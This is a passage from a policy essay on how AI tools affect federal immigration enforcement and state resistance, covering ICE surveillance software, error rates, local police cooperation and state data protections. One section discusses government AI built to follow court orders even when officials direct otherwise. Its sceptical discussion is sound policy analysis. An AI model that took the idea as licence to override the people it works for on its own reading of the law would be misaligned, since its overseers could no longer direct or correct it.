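As of late 2026, AI agents can work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of a caseworker's job is also desk work, such as comparing records, applying rules and drafting letters. Existing AI could therefore plausibly take over a large part of finding people and deciding cases.

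ICE is still hiring people to find its targets. It is fast-tracking a $100 million programme to place 142 intelligence analysts in Washington and more than two dozen other cities, according to Paro (2026) in *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter critical of Palantir. People without a fixed address, a bank account or a car in their own name leave few records for any system to search.

An AI system would also make errors. If it checked the roughly 325 million people who live lawfully in the United States and got 99.9 per cent of them right, it would still wrongly flag 325,000. Sania and colleagues note that some databases used in the plate-reader searches are out of date. Biometric Update's *Data, quotas and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement* reports that agents using ELITE with a face-scanning app have detained US citizens and lawful visa holders. Errors restrain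 a government only if courts or voters penalise it for them, and a government that wants more arrests may accept many errors.

Just Security points out that people tend to defer to automated results, so the human checks on AI output that agencies often cite in response may be weak. Sania and colleagues cite an extreme wartime example in which Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system recommended, mainly confirming that the target was a man.

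Courts can also stop the use of shared data. According to Paro, DHS has received voter records from at least 47 states. On 9 October 2026, a judge blocked the federal government from running state voter rolls through its databases, and the Justice Department asked to continue. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI agents could act faster than judges, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. That danger is greatest for decisions a computer can carry out by itself. A deportation still takes days or weeks, which gives judges more time to intervene.

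### Making arrests

ICE has sought more help from local police as its software has spread, whereas it should need less if the software were replacing them. DHS lists ELITE as operational from June 2025, and ICE has since greatly expanded its force of deputised local officers. This doesn't prove that the tools had no effect, because Congress also gave ICE far more money and the administration demanded more arrests. But it suggests that better leads and local officers complement each other, because someone has to visit the additional addresses that the software finds.

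Arrests can require many officers. Phenomenal World's *Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes a September 2025 raid on a 130-unit apartment building in Chicago, in which hundreds of federal officers made 37 arrests. Most arrests need fewer officers, but ICE also needs people to transport, guard and feed detainees.

Better information can reduce the cost of each arrest by preventing wasted visits. In the delegation model, however, even if monitoring were free, the physical cost of an arrest would have to fall by more than 80 per cent before the centre would make arrests itself.

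Robots could replace the cooperation of local police if they became cheap and reliable enough. Drones can already follow a car, but entering a crowded home and restraining a frightened person without injuring anyone is much harder for a robot than repetitive factory work. The federal government would also have to store, charge and repair the robots near where they worked, and local people could obstruct them. A federal robot police force is therefore a remote possibility, and Congress would have to pay for it.

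A government can also punish people by changing its records. In April 2025 the Social Security Administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its list of dead people, without needing help from local officers. Being on the list makes it difficult to work legally or keep a bank account. Cancelling a permit, stopping a benefit or freezing an account also mostly involves changing a record. AI threatens a subunit's leverage most in areas like these, and less where enforcement requires detaining people, inspecting buildings or controlling a crowd.

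### The centre's other dependencies

The fourth premise is true but narrower than it seems. A federal government that no longer needed state police would still need Congress to fund it, and it might lose in court or at the next election. Those checks failed in Prussia and have sometimes worked in the United States, so their strength depends on more than technology.

The centre may also come to depend on its suppliers. ICE gave Palantir the ImmigrationOS contract without competitive bidding, citing urgency and saying that only Palantir could deliver it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that an agency's past reliance on one company could become a permanent reason to avoid competition. The podcast *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026) discusses Chinmayi Sharma's argument that such companies are now part of an automated enforcement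 system outside traditional democratic channels.

A company could refuse to help, as a sheriff can, but it answers to its owners rather than to local voters, and it may lose a valuable contract if it refuses. Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, contrasts the lack of any means to shut down automated immigration enforcement with a bill in Congress that would let the homeland security secretary shut down some private AI models in an emergency.

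### How states use AI themselves

States and cities can buy much of the same technology. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty uses of AI by American governments. Federal agencies mostly used it for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory oversight, while cities mostly used it to improve services and states did some of both. Thirty selected cases cannot show how common each use is, but the pattern suggests that the federal government has so far put more effort into the uses that would help it bypass the states.

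A state could use AI to audit every search of its databases, compare federal agents' reports with video, or help residents challenge a detention. AI could also help small towns run programmes they would otherwise hand to the federal government. The federal government would still have an advantage over a state with the same software, because only it can combine records from the whole country.

A state government's use of AI can also harm the state's own residents. Sania and colleagues report that during a trial of a welfare-fraud system in Amsterdam, officials found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. The city abandoned the system after a series of bias audits. Although the Netherlands is a unitary state, the case shows that a local government can test and reject a system without waiting for the central government.

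### Protections and their costs

A government cannot hand over information it does not have. A 2019 law in Washington State stopped local police from collecting immigration status. As a result, the state's jails lost the federal money that Alameda County was still receiving, and the state later set aside its own funds to replace it. Lee also wants states to list all their data-sharing agreements and examine their contracts with companies such as Flock. He admits that collecting less can look like a step backwards. It also has practical drawbacks. For example, a city that doesn't know which residents speak little English will find it harder to send them translated health warnings.

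**Keeping records under state control.** A state can hold on to its database and answer individual requests instead of handing over a copy. Since 2019, New York has barred its motor-vehicle department from giving most records to immigration agencies without a judge's order. The federal government retaliated in 2020 by shutting New Yorkers out of programmes that speed up border crossings, but later backed down. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed a Justice Department lawsuit against the law. Such a rule can slow urgent police work, because an officer who stops a car late at night may need an answer within seconds. Recording the reason for each search helps only if somebody reads the entries, and Sania and colleagues found that police often gave such vague reasons for searching Flock's data that audits were useless.

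States could hire their own engineers and share systems with one another to rely less on federal platforms. This would be expensive, and small states might come to depend on the same vendors as the federal government. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether Congress should extend Section 1983, the law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights, to cover a state's misuse of AI. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein argues that states should be allowed to regulate AI because federalism stops any single institution from controlling AI's future. This would give states influence over companies, but they still could not regulate the software federal agencies use.

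**AI that refuses unlawful orders.** Designers could build government AI systems to obey the law even when an official tells them not to. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest systems that comply automatically with court orders, which would help states because they have relied heavily on courts. But Rozenshtein says nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Somebody also has to decide disputed legal questions, and a president's lawyers could give the system opinions that favour him. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents may increasingly write and interpret the law they are supposed to follow.

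Even an AI system that always followed the law would not replace officials who can refuse to enforce it. Congress passed the fugitive slave laws and the Supreme Court upheld them, so such a system in the 1850s would have returned people to slavery. The same system would have admitted the nine Black students at Little Rock, because a federal court had ordered their admission.

### Central enforcement against local abuse

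The Little Rock example is part of a wider case for reducing the central government's need for local help. Lee quotes Riker, who wrote in 1964 that anyone who disapproved of racism should disapprove of American federalism. With better tools, the federal government might have acted sooner against the southern sheriffs and registrars who denied Black citizens their rights.

AI could make such abuses easier to find. If a state's registrars rejected 100,000 voter applications in a year, an AI system that cost 10 cents a file could read them all for $10,000. Federal lawyers could then look for counties that treated similar applicants of different races differently. They could search complaints against police the same way. Rozenshtein, despite his warnings, accepts that automated decisions could be more consistent and just than those of many separate officials.

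Still, better tools for detecting abuses would not have helped much after Reconstruction, when federal officials knew about the violence and lacked the will to stop it. The Voting Rights Act worked because Congress and the President had decided to enforce it. A future administration could instead use the same detection tools to remove eligible voters from the rolls.

State data protections written to keep ICE out of state records could also block civil-rights investigators looking into racist policing, and the police under investigation may hold the evidence. Requiring a judge's order would still let investigators seek access. But they often need thousands of records to show a pattern of discrimination, so the judge would have to approve the kind of bulk search that the protections were meant to prevent.
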